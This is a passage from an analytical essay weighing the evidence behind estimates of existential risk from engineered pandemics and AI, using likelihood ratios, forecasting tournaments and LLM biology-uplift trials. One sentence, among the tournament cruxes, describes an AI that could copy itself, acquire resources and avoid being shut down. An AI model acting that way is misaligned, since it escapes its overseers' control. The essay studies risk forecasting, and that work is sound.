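The 5 percent is a guess, but flaws are common enough to make it reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One safety analysis for the collider in New York State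 took about 30 steps to conclude that the danger was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the 2 in a billion limit.

The other guess, the 1 percent risk if the reasoning fails, affects the result just as much but has much less support. If that risk were 0.01 percent, the ratio needed would be about 5,800 instead of 69. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. A proponent can't use his own figure, since that would assume what he is trying to prove. The figure should be the probability the reader would have given if the experts had said nothing.

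The conclusion of a safety argument is often still true when the argument has a flaw. The New York collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case hadn't allowed for the fact that people can only observe a past in which they survived. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

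Critics can also reduce the chance of failure by offering a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.25 percent. If the risk is still 1 percent when both are wrong, the ratio needed rises from 69 to about 1,300. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had this structure. Physicists pointed to the survival of dense stars, and they also argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would get caught inside the Earth.

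The formula makes little difference to estimates that aren't tiny. With the guesses used here, the biorisk experts' 1 percent stays at 1 percent, so the formula doesn't bring it closer to Ord's estimate. With the same guesses, the superforecasters' 0.01 percent rises to 0.06 percent, and the reader needs a ratio of 58. Starting from one in a million, which is a hundred times lower than 0.01 percent, the reader would need only slightly stronger evidence, with a ratio of 69.

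However, the formula may not suit the superforecasters' estimates. The tournament asked for all-things-considered estimates, so a careful forecaster would already have allowed for being wrong, and adding another allowance would count the same doubt twice. The formula fits a published calculation better than a survey answer, although probably few people who write down 0.01 percent have considered whether their reasoning fails more than 1 time in 100.

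### The same calculation for AI

Both very high and very low estimates carry a burden of argument. Suppose a reader starts from the 10 percent median in the latest AI Impacts survey, which is odds of 1 to 9, and meets one person who says 95 percent and another who says 0.01 percent. The odds for 95 percent are 19 to 1, so the first person needs evidence that is 19 × 9, or 171, times more probable if the catastrophe will happen than if it will not. The second needs evidence that is about 1,100 times more probable if it will not happen than if it will. The skeptic therefore has the heavier burden, although 0.01 percent may sound more moderate than 95 percent.

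A different starting probability can reverse this result. The table repeats the calculation for the two tournament medians and for the mean in the AI Impacts survey. The tournament's question covered only extinction by 2100, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

| Starting probability | Ratio needed to reach 95% | Ratio needed, the other way, to reach 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 5,000 | 38 |
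| 3% (tournament's AI experts) | 610 | 310 |
| 10% (survey median) | 171 | 1,100 |
| 18.3% (survey mean) | 85 | 2,200 |

The two burdens are equal at a starting probability of about 4 percent, which lies between the estimate from the tournament's AI experts and the survey median. Whether the pessimist or the skeptic needs more evidence therefore depends on which group of experts the reader consults, and the two sides will make no progress debating the burden of proof until they agree on which group to use.

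Doubt about a person's reasoning affects the two estimates unequally. Suppose each argument has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk is 10 percent if it is. The 95 percent estimate then falls to 91 percent, while the 0.01 percent estimate rises to 0.5 percent, a fiftyfold increase. Ord and colleagues point out that such doubt can raise or lower an estimate, but a small chance of error matters most for nearly certain estimates, and 0.01 percent is much closer to 0 than 95 percent is to 100.

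### Counting the same evidence twice

A reader can meet a low burden by mistakenly counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the falling price of synthetic DNA has a likelihood ratio of 4, and biologists who know about it put the risk at 1 percent. Without that evidence, they would have said about 0.25 percent. A reader starts from their 1 percent, reads about the falling price in Ord's book, multiplies the odds by 4 and arrives at 3.9 percent. She has passed 1 in 30 without learning anything the biologists didn't know, because their estimate already took the falling price into account.

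The mistake is easy to make because a probability doesn't show what evidence went into it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* quotes the decision theorist Peter Morris, who wrote in 1974 that an expert's probability represents what the expert knows, but "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information". Pettigrew and Weisberg give the example of a patient who hears his doctor's diagnosis without seeing the test data behind it. If he later finds a test result that supports the diagnosis, he shouldn't become more confident in it, because his doctor has already considered that result.

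The tournament's records show that most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to build, and several forecasters thought attack would be easier than defence. Participants also discussed past laboratory escapes and Japan's use of biological weapons in the Second World War. A proponent who starts from the tournament's figures can't use these points again to raise those figures. Many forecasters also argued that biological weapons have little military value because an attacker can't aim them, and teams used the historical frequency of great epidemics. A critic who starts from the superforecasters' 0.01 percent and then lowers it because states have no use for such weapons is likewise counting the same reason twice.

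Double counting can also happen between experts. Suppose two virologists both say 1 percent. If they based their estimates on the same evidence, the pooled answer is 1 percent, a case where *Every pooling rule has its world* finds the geometric mean exact. But suppose each began at 0.1 percent and raised her estimate because of a different, independent discovery. Each discovery then multiplies the odds by about 10, and together they raise the probability to about 9 percent. If each had instead begun at even odds and independently found reasons for reassurance, the combined answer would be 0.01 percent. The same pair of answers can therefore support probabilities almost a thousand times apart, so a good survey would ask experts what changed their minds as well as what they concluded.

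After the reader has taken expert opinion as her starting point, only two kinds of evidence should move her away from it. The first is evidence the experts didn't have, such as a secret weapons programme or, if they made their forecasts in 2022, a laboratory result from 2025. The second is evidence they demonstrably misjudged. She should correct their mistake rather than count that evidence again in full. If the experts treated a discovery as having a likelihood ratio of 2 and it deserved 6, she should multiply the odds by 3.

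To show that experts misjudged something, a proponent needs to point to a wrong number, a failed forecast or a step they left out. Saying only that they underrated the falling price of DNA restates the disagreement. The superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI progress are the clearest example of such an error in this dispute, because their numbers are on record and the outcomes are known.

### What a newspaper can show and an argument usually can't

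Ordinary evidence, such as a local newspaper's lottery report, can supply a ratio far larger than 345 or 34,500. Suppose a lottery draws one number from ten million, and the newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99 times in 100 and otherwise prints one of the 9,999,999 wrong numbers at random. If it reports that 4,261,907 won, the probability that this number won rises from one in ten million to 99 percent.

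A false report would hardly ever contain that particular number, as with the numbered urn in Laplace's example. When another number wins, the newspaper prints 4,261,907 only about once in a billion times, so the likelihood ratio is about 990 million.

*Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence, No Ifs Ands or Buts About It* (2013), a post on an anti-Christian blog, attributes the lottery example to the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, who uses it to argue that Sagan's slogan is demonstrably false. The post calls the example "almost insane". Craig is right that ordinary evidence can establish something very improbable. But the example doesn't refute the slogan if "extraordinary" means having a large likelihood ratio, because the newspaper report's ratio is enormous.

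A lottery win is much harder to believe when the ticket holder reports it himself. Suppose a friend says his ticket has won, and 1 in 1,000 losers would say so as a joke. The win is as improbable as before, but his claim has a likelihood ratio of at most 1,000, so the chance that he has won is only about 1 in 10,000.

A persuasive argument for a high risk is more like the friend's announcement than the newspaper's report, because clever people often argue well for false claims. If such an argument exists for 90 percent of true claims of this kind and 30 percent of false ones, the ratio is 3. However convincing an argument feels, its ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability of meeting it when the claim is false. A ratio of 345 would require that fewer than 3 in 1,000 false claims have an equally convincing argument behind them.

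The way arguments reach their readers makes this worse. Suppose a writer defending a false claim has only a 1 in 100 chance of producing an argument this persuasive. If a reader picked one writer at random, being persuaded would be evidence with a likelihood ratio of up to 100. But if a hundred people write independently and readers pass around the best result, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them succeeds, and the ratio is at most 1.6. Ord's book went through a less formal version of this selection, since most people who read it heard about it because others found it convincing.

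Neither side persuaded the other in the tournament run by Karger and colleagues, which is consistent with this. The forecasters behaved as if the other side's arguments had likelihood ratios close to 1. They may have been stubborn, but they may also have been right to think they would have heard equally good arguments whichever side was correct.

Arguments can provide stronger evidence when they contain something that would be hard to produce if the claim were false, such as a valid proof or an experiment that other laboratories can repeat. Even then, evidence about one stage on the path to catastrophe can raise the total probability only by a limited amount. Suppose someone starts from the superforecasters' 0.01 percent and spreads her doubt evenly over the five stages, which gives each a probability of about 16 percent. Proof that the pathogen was possible would multiply the total by about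 6, to 0.06 percent. Proof of three stages would raise it to 2.5 percent, which is still below Ord's figure. Someone who starts from the biorisk experts' 1 percent would give each stage about 40 percent, so proof of one stage would raise her total to 2.5 percent and proof of a second would raise it above 6 percent.

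## Testing the case for the risk

Once a reader knows how strong the evidence for a risk must be, she can test the proponent's case one argument at a time. For each argument, she should ask how likely she would be to see the same evidence if the risk were tiny, and whether the experts who doubt the risk already accept the argument.

It also helps to note which stage of the path to catastrophe an argument supports, because an argument can be right about one stage and leave the others as doubtful as before. Ord's path, as divided earlier, has five stages: a sufficiently dangerous pathogen is possible, someone makes it, it gets out, defences fail almost everywhere, and any survivors never recover.

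### Auditing Ord's chapter

Ord lists several pathogens that escaped from laboratories. He concludes that even the most secure laboratories aren't safe enough for work on anything that could cause a pandemic at least as bad as the 1918 influenza. Thorstad doesn't dispute the escapes, but says that nobody thinks a pandemic on the scale of 1918 would be an existential catastrophe. In 2014 the US government commissioned a report on this kind of research. It runs to about a thousand pages and covers escapes, and the worst outcome it models is 80 million deaths, or about 1 percent of humanity. Laboratory workers make mistakes whether or not anyone can build a pathogen that would end civilisation, so the escapes are little evidence that such a pathogen is possible. They do support the third stage, because a laboratory that had one might well let it out.

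Ord then turns to state weapons programmes. The largest was the Soviet Union's, which employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories and reportedly stockpiled over 20 tons of smallpox. Thorstad complains that Ord leaves out how little the programme achieved. He quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that in 20 years the Soviets never developed a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. But armies want weapons they can aim and control, so this failure doesn't show that the Soviets couldn't have made a catastrophic pathogen. A pathogen that threatened everyone would be useless on a battlefield, which suggests that states have little reason to try to make one.

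Ord answers that a state might want such a pathogen as a deterrent. Thorstad points out that states already have nuclear weapons for that purpose, and that these are much easier to target. A deterrent also works only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept its programme secret. A state that had built a doomsday pathogen to deter others would probably have hinted at it by now, so the lack of any such hint is weak evidence that no state has one.

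Biological weapons have killed few people so far, but Ord warns that the record is short and that death tolls may follow a power law. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event rarer by the same factor, so enormous events remain possible even if nobody has seen one. The estimate then depends almost entirely on that factor. An event that kills 8 billion people is nearly four tenfold steps above one that kills a million, so it is about 70 times rarer if each step makes events three times rarer, and 8,000 times rarer if each step makes them ten times rarer. There is too little data to settle which factor is right. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. According to Thorstad, even the published power-law estimate most favourable to Ord puts the risk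 orders of magnitude below 1 in 30.

Ord's argument about wider access to biotechnology is more interesting. He says that as more people learn to use a technique, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to do terrible harm. Suppose 1 person in 10 million would end civilisation if they could. If 10,000 people can use the technique, the chance that the group includes such a person is 1 in 1,000. If 10 million people can, the chance is 63 percent. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that a technique capable of ending civilisation will exist and that huge numbers of people will be able to use it. Thorstad objects that Ord never argues for these assumptions, and only asks what will happen when enough people can use such a technique.

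The number of people with relevant skills has already grown a lot without much effect on deaths from biological attacks. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and that the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. So either very few biologists want to carry out such an attack, or doing so takes much more than the right degree. Either explanation would be good news, but neither would necessarily hold if the technology improved.

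Ord's example of people with the motive is the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which had several thousand members, some with advanced skills in chemistry and biology. It killed 22 people with nerve agents and tried but failed to weaponise anthrax. Thorstad says that, whatever the cult wanted, the example concerns motives, and Ord needed to show that biotechnology will give such people the means. The case also supports the skeptics, because a large group with money, scientists and a willingness to kill failed completely with biological weapons. Its most famous chemical attack also killed far fewer people than it could have, because the members had not worked out how to release the gas.

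### What the replies rescue

One forum commenter objected that COVID-19, Thorstad's example, is the wrong model for the worst pandemics. That criticism of the example was right, but another commenter replied that Ord hadn't addressed deadlier diseases either. The objection removes a bad reason for thinking the risk is tiny without showing that it is large.

The first commenter also objected to the use of present-day evidence. Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century, and amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is now. Even if we were certain of that, we would have no direct evidence of it today. The Soviet programme is limited as evidence for the same reason, since its scientists had the technology of the 1980s.

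If we would see no attacks using the technology of 2085 whether the risk was high or low, then seeing none has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the reader's starting probability unchanged. This is a strong reply to a critic who treats the lack of evidence as evidence of safety. But the missing evidence can't raise the estimate either, and anyone could use the same reply to defend a risk of 1 in 3 as easily as 1 in 30.

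A claim about technology in 2085 also usually implies something about earlier decades, such as the 2030s and 2040s. The commenter who had defended Thorstad suggested checking whether laboratory accidents have become more common as the price of reading DNA has fallen, and extending the trend. He added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the overall effect isn't obvious. If a proponent says that biology will become steadily more dangerous, we can ask what they expect to see by 2035.

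The argument about wider access holds up best, because it is valid and could become stronger over time. The record of laboratory escapes still supports one stage of the case. The Soviet programme shows that a government will spend heavily on dangerous pathogens. The deterrence argument, however, is little more than a suggestion, and the Aum Shinrikyo example adds almost nothing. Ord also describes weak safeguards, such as a biological weapons treaty with a tiny staff and no means of enforcement, and Thorstad agrees with most of that.

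Nearly all of this concerns the first three stages. It would look much the same in a world where the worst engineered pandemic kills 50 million people and civilisation survives. So Thorstad is right that the chapter contains little to persuade someone who starts from the superforecasters' figure. But someone who starts from the biorisk experts' 1 percent needs only modest evidence, and might reasonably think the argument about access provides it, as long as the experts hadn't already taken that argument into account.

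### Evidence that proponents can't publish

Some proponents say their evidence is too dangerous to publish. An outsider can't examine that evidence, but she can ask how often people would say this if their evidence were weak. Suppose people with a strong secret scenario would claim to have one 90 percent of the time. People with a weak scenario might make the same claim 60 percent of the time, since most of them think theirs is strong. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the claim is very weak evidence that the scenario is strong. If everyone in a field follows a rule against discussing details, people with strong and weak scenarios withhold them equally often, and the ratio is 1.

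Secrecy also justifies some gaps in an argument better than others. Nobody should publish instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, so it is understandable to leave out details about the early stages of a catastrophe. But an attacker would probably gain little from an argument that the survivors of a collapse could never rebuild. If a proponent is just as vague about recovery as about pathogens, the danger of sharing details doesn't fully explain the vagueness.

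Doubters, like proponents, may have evidence they can't publish. Transformer reports that national security agencies restrict some important information about biological threats. The AI company Anthropic has said that, partly for this reason, it has a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and what they could do. A company that worries about the danger may therefore know less about it than officials do. An official who knows about several failed plots, for example, may have good reason to doubt the risk but be unable to disclose it.

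Proponents shouldn't publish everything to win the argument. If ten researchers know the same dangerous detail and any of them can release it, the one who least appreciates the danger will decide for all ten. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* takes its title from this kind of problem, which is a good reason to let a group decide.

Reviewers with the right expertise and permission to see sensitive material could also check the evidence in confidence. Proponents and critics would each choose half of them. Each reviewer would write down a probability for each stage before and after reading the secret case, and the group would publish only those numbers. Suppose a strong case would lead 80 percent of such reviewers to change their probabilities substantially, and a weak case would lead 20 percent to do so. If four out of five did, the odds that the case is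 strong would rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 64. The real factor would be smaller, because reviewers reading the same document may make the same mistake.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a partial precedent. The study tested whether AI systems help beginners with laboratory work related to viruses. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, assessed the risks of publishing, and authorised publication. The board was deciding what was safe to release, not whether a case was convincing, and two of the study's funders had a representative on it. Still, the study shows that researchers can get outside specialists to review sensitive work before the public sees it.

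### Showing the case to people who doubt it

When the evidence is public, a simpler test is to show it to skeptical experts and see whether they change their minds. In the 2022 tournament, months of debate about AI barely changed either side's views.

Several people thought the test hadn't been fair. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were meeting the arguments about AI extinction for the first time, and had to absorb them while answering a dozen other questions. One participant said comments and messages dwindled over the months, and another said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

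The tournament's organisers responded in April and May 2023 with the 22-person project mentioned earlier, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. Eleven participants were skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the project and is now called Coefficient Giving, recommended most of them.

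For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks each skeptic had a video call with a worried participant, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The skeptics also questioned outside experts on AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe.

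| | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one of the six mentioned learning something about the question itself, namely how often other species have died out since humans appeared. The skeptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they didn't clearly move in either direction.

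Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since by the end each side could list the other's main arguments fairly well. But a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that when the skeptics summarised the worried group's case, they left out its first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side thought the other's outcome needed a long chain of events, which is a disagreement about the starting probability.

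The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 and made forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic's estimate and a typical worried participant's only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

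The gap can't close much faster, because a low estimate leaves little room for large expected changes. If C is a crux, a consistent forecaster's present estimate has to satisfy

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe | C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe | not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and the chance of an event C at 20 percent. If C happens, she will raise her estimate to 3.37 percent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41 percent. A skeptic who starts at 0.1 percent can't think there is more than a 10 percent chance that her estimate will ever go above 1 percent, or it would already be higher. So when a skeptic says she doesn't expect to change her mind, she may just be consistent. To find out whether she is open to evidence, we should ask how far an unlikely result would move her estimate.

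### What it means that nobody moved

Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the result counted against the worried side. He wrote that if an argument can't bring smart people with a good forecasting record anywhere near its conclusion, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. He added that worried researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

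The skeptics' failure to change their minds is some evidence that the case for the risk is weak, but its strength is easy to overstate. Suppose a strong case had a 50 percent chance of moving skeptics like these, and a weak case had a 10 percent chance. The chance of seeing no movement is then 50 percent with a strong case and 90 percent with a weak one, so the result cuts the odds that the case is strong by a little less than half. The skeptics had also all been through the tournament, and their estimates had remained below 1 percent. Anyone the arguments could easily persuade might already have moved above that limit and been ineligible for the second project.

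The skeptics also failed to persuade the worried group. They had 80 hours each, a good forecasting record and a willing audience, yet the worried group's median estimate ended more than 160 times higher than theirs. If failure to persuade counts against a 20 percent estimate, it also counts against a 0.12 percent estimate. Many members of the worried group had built careers on the problem and may have been harder to persuade, but that would only weaken the evidence against the skeptics' estimate, not eliminate it.

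Experts rarely abandon their position after working with an opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed such projects on subjects other than existential risk. About 34 percent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said that they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated. These figures may overstate how often beliefs shift, because the survey left out everyone whose collaboration fell apart.

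Lasting disagreement is less strange than a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann makes it look. Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same probabilities, know each other's present estimates, and know that both are rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical starting probabilities problematic, and in this dispute it is clearly false. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

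The collaboration shows that the public evidence in 2023 wasn't strong enough to overcome the difference between the two sides, because very strong evidence brings people together even when they start far apart. So if a worried person put the risk at 20 percent and a reasonable skeptic put it at 0.12 percent, neither could expect the other to accept their number. That supports the modest conclusion that the proponents haven't met their burden of argument, but it doesn't show that their number is too high.

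Neither project tested the case for Ord's estimate in this way, so we don't know whether a skeptical virologist would change her mind after spending 80 hours on the best arguments for a 1 in 30 risk.

### Asking in advance what would change people's minds

People can easily explain away a result after seeing it, so it helps to ask experts beforehand how much each possible result would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study that did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median was 0.3 percent. When the experts imagined that an AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test about fixing problems in virus experiments, their median rose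 to 1.5 percent. This increase in the odds corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5 for that result.

Most of them didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, the biosecurity group that created the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Anyone who had given the median answers should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5 percent.

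There is some reason to doubt that experts did this. Later in 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters almost the same question about 2028. Their median was again 0.3 percent. They were a different group, and some may not have heard about the test, so the result doesn't show that anyone broke a promise. But people who imagine an AI passing a hard test may also imagine that AI has transformed biology by then. When an AI passes the test and laboratories look the same as before, 1.5 percent can seem too high.

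An AI model's high test score matters much less if the model doesn't help people in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested whether it does. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

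The trial doesn't show that AI was useless. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin, and tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. A non-significant result was therefore 64 percent likely if AI doubled the odds and about 95 percent likely if AI made no difference, so it favours no effect over a doubling by a ratio of only about 1.5. The ratio is about 3.5 when no effect is compared with a tripling.

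Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more helpful. Its participants were beginners, while most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled people. The trial is good evidence that doing well on a virology test didn't make those models good at teaching beginners, but much weaker evidence about how they would affect more skilled people.

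The result also surprised the experts. Before seeing it, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 12 percent of people to succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists expected 30 and 40 percent, the least accurate forecasts of the three groups, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be noise. Perhaps people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. This is a reason to be cautious about virologists' forecasts of what beginners can do, even though virologists know the work best.

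Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The change was small, but the estimates also moved closer together, which had barely happened during months of argument about AI. The trial may not be the only cause, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

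They also said what further evidence would change their minds. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median forecaster would put the risk for 2028 at 0.7 percent. Ord and his critics could make similar commitments about each stage of his path. A critic who can't think of any result that would raise his estimate isn't really asking for stronger evidence, and a proponent has the same problem if he can't think of one that would lower his.

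Such commitments would also have to cover the later stages, since an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from an existential catastrophe. If the yearly risk of such an epidemic stayed at 0.3 percent, there would be an average of 0.3 per century, and each would need about a 1 in 9 chance of ending in existential catastrophe for the total risk to reach Ord's 1 in 30. At 1.5 percent a year, each would need about a 1 in 45 chance. Neither the virology test nor the trial provides evidence about that chance, which depends on how well defences would hold and whether the survivors could rebuild.

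## Deciding what to do when the case falls short

A reader who rejects Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 still has to give existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics some probability above zero. It might be 1 percent, 0.01 percent or one in a million, depending on whom she trusts. She then has to decide what anyone should do about a risk of that size.

### Expected deaths

One way to compare risks is to multiply each risk's probability by the number of people it would kill. About 8.2 billion people are alive today.

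| Probability that everyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 273 million |
| 1 in 3,000 | 2.7 million |
| One in a million | 8,200 |

Dividing Ord's figure by a hundred still leaves 2.7 million expected deaths. Failing to justify an estimate therefore does not show that people can ignore the risk.

The figure of 2.7 million deaths is an average of a very likely outcome in which no one dies and a very unlikely one in which everyone does. The first row overstates the deaths that Ord's estimate implies, because he also counts collapses with survivors. The table also uses today's population, although many of these people will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. It leaves out smaller disasters and everyone who would have lived after a catastrophe. Most importantly, it doesn't show how much of the risk anyone could remove, or at what cost.

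Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on prevention. Their case doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority. They point out that one prominent longtermist argument would justify prevention even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, so democratic governments can't use it as a guide. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* finds that even the low forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply quite high spending. That result depends on several assumptions, including that cost-effective measures exist.

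### A 1 percent chance of very high stakes

The stakes become far larger once future generations count, and Richard Yetter-Chappell and Thorstad have argued about whether even a small probability then makes the expected stakes high. Thorstad had called the arguments inconclusive for the "time of perils" hypothesis, which predicts that existential risk will fall. If it doesn't fall, preventing one catastrophe may only give humanity a little time before the next. Yetter-Chappell replied that a hypothesis can deserve a probability of 1 percent even when the arguments for it are inconclusive, and that 1 percent is enough when the stakes are extremely high.

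For example, suppose someone is 99 percent sure of a model in which preventing a catastrophe is worth 1 unit, and gives 1 percent to a model in which it is worth a million. The expected value is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,001

Nearly all of the expected value comes from the model she thinks is probably wrong. But if she should give that model a probability of only one in a billion, it adds 0.001, and the expected value is about 1. Chappell also allows that an equally large possible harm could cancel the possible gain.

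In December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad named this kind of argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". He had argued that claims such as the time of perils are initially implausible and that nobody has supplied enough evidence for them. Someone who makes the gambit disputes neither point, but still assigns the claim a high enough probability to support their conclusion. His starkest example comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who considers an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. If that estimate has a 0.01 percent chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ is worth 10²⁸ lives.

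Thorstad objects that anyone can make this kind of argument, because there is no limit to the scenarios people can invent. Pascal's Wager says that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. The usual objection is that there might instead be a god who sends believers to hell for amusement. Thorstad's Christmas carols example, discussed earlier, serves the same purpose, and he adds a future dictator named Carol who tortures every living being.

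Hiller and Hasan make a related argument in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, where a stranger promises someone an astronomical reward in return for her wallet. They say she can discount the tiny chance of the reward if there are many other symmetric possibilities. For instance, another stranger might be just as likely to reward her for keeping the wallet.

Thorstad's other objection is that the gambit gets expensive with repetition. If a payoff depends on several claims all being true, their probabilities multiply. Six claims at 1 percent each give 10⁻¹², which wipes out a trillionfold advantage. (The multiplication assumes that each 1 percent already takes the earlier claims as true. Claims that support one another would shrink the total less.)

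Some philosophers also think that people should ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. As Thorstad notes, Émile Borel set the threshold at about one in a million, and Bradley Monton sets it at 5 in 10¹⁶. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is above both thresholds. But if the payoff also depends on six other claims, each with a 1 percent probability, the overall probability falls to 10⁻¹⁷, which is below even Monton's threshold.

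Chappell answered in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1 percent was an illustration for readers who already found such a figure reasonable. Thorstad had called the time of perils "probably false" and concluded that this may count against the overwhelming importance of preventing catastrophes. Chappell objected that being probably false isn't enough to support that conclusion. He also replied, as mentioned earlier, that the rival scenarios are far less credible.

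Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and a verdict of "inconclusive" was too weak to support the conclusion Thorstad drew. But a probability of 1 percent is a claim too, and high stakes alone give someone who starts from a much lower probability no reason to adopt it. Thorstad grants that longtermists can perhaps make the gambit once, depending on the numbers, so the two disagree mainly about the probability. Thorstad says it isn't obvious whether the strong versions of the time of perils hypothesis deserve a probability near 1 percent, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

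Thorstad and Chappell also disagree about who has to argue for an extreme claim. Thorstad wants extensive argument from anyone who gives such a claim a nontrivial probability. Chappell replies that Thorstad can't treat his own starting probability as the default that everyone else must argue against. The reply seems fair when one person is trying to persuade another, since the persuader has to supply the reasons, but it doesn't settle what either of them should believe.

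Little of this affects the case for preventing engineered pandemics, which can rest entirely on the lives of people alive today. It then needs one small probability instead of a chain of them, and nobody has to make that probability up. The superforecasters' 0.01 percent, which a critic might cite as evidence of doubt, implies 820,000 expected deaths. Thorstad's naming game does raise the useful question of whether a precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. It could if researchers made dangerous pathogens to study them and one escaped.

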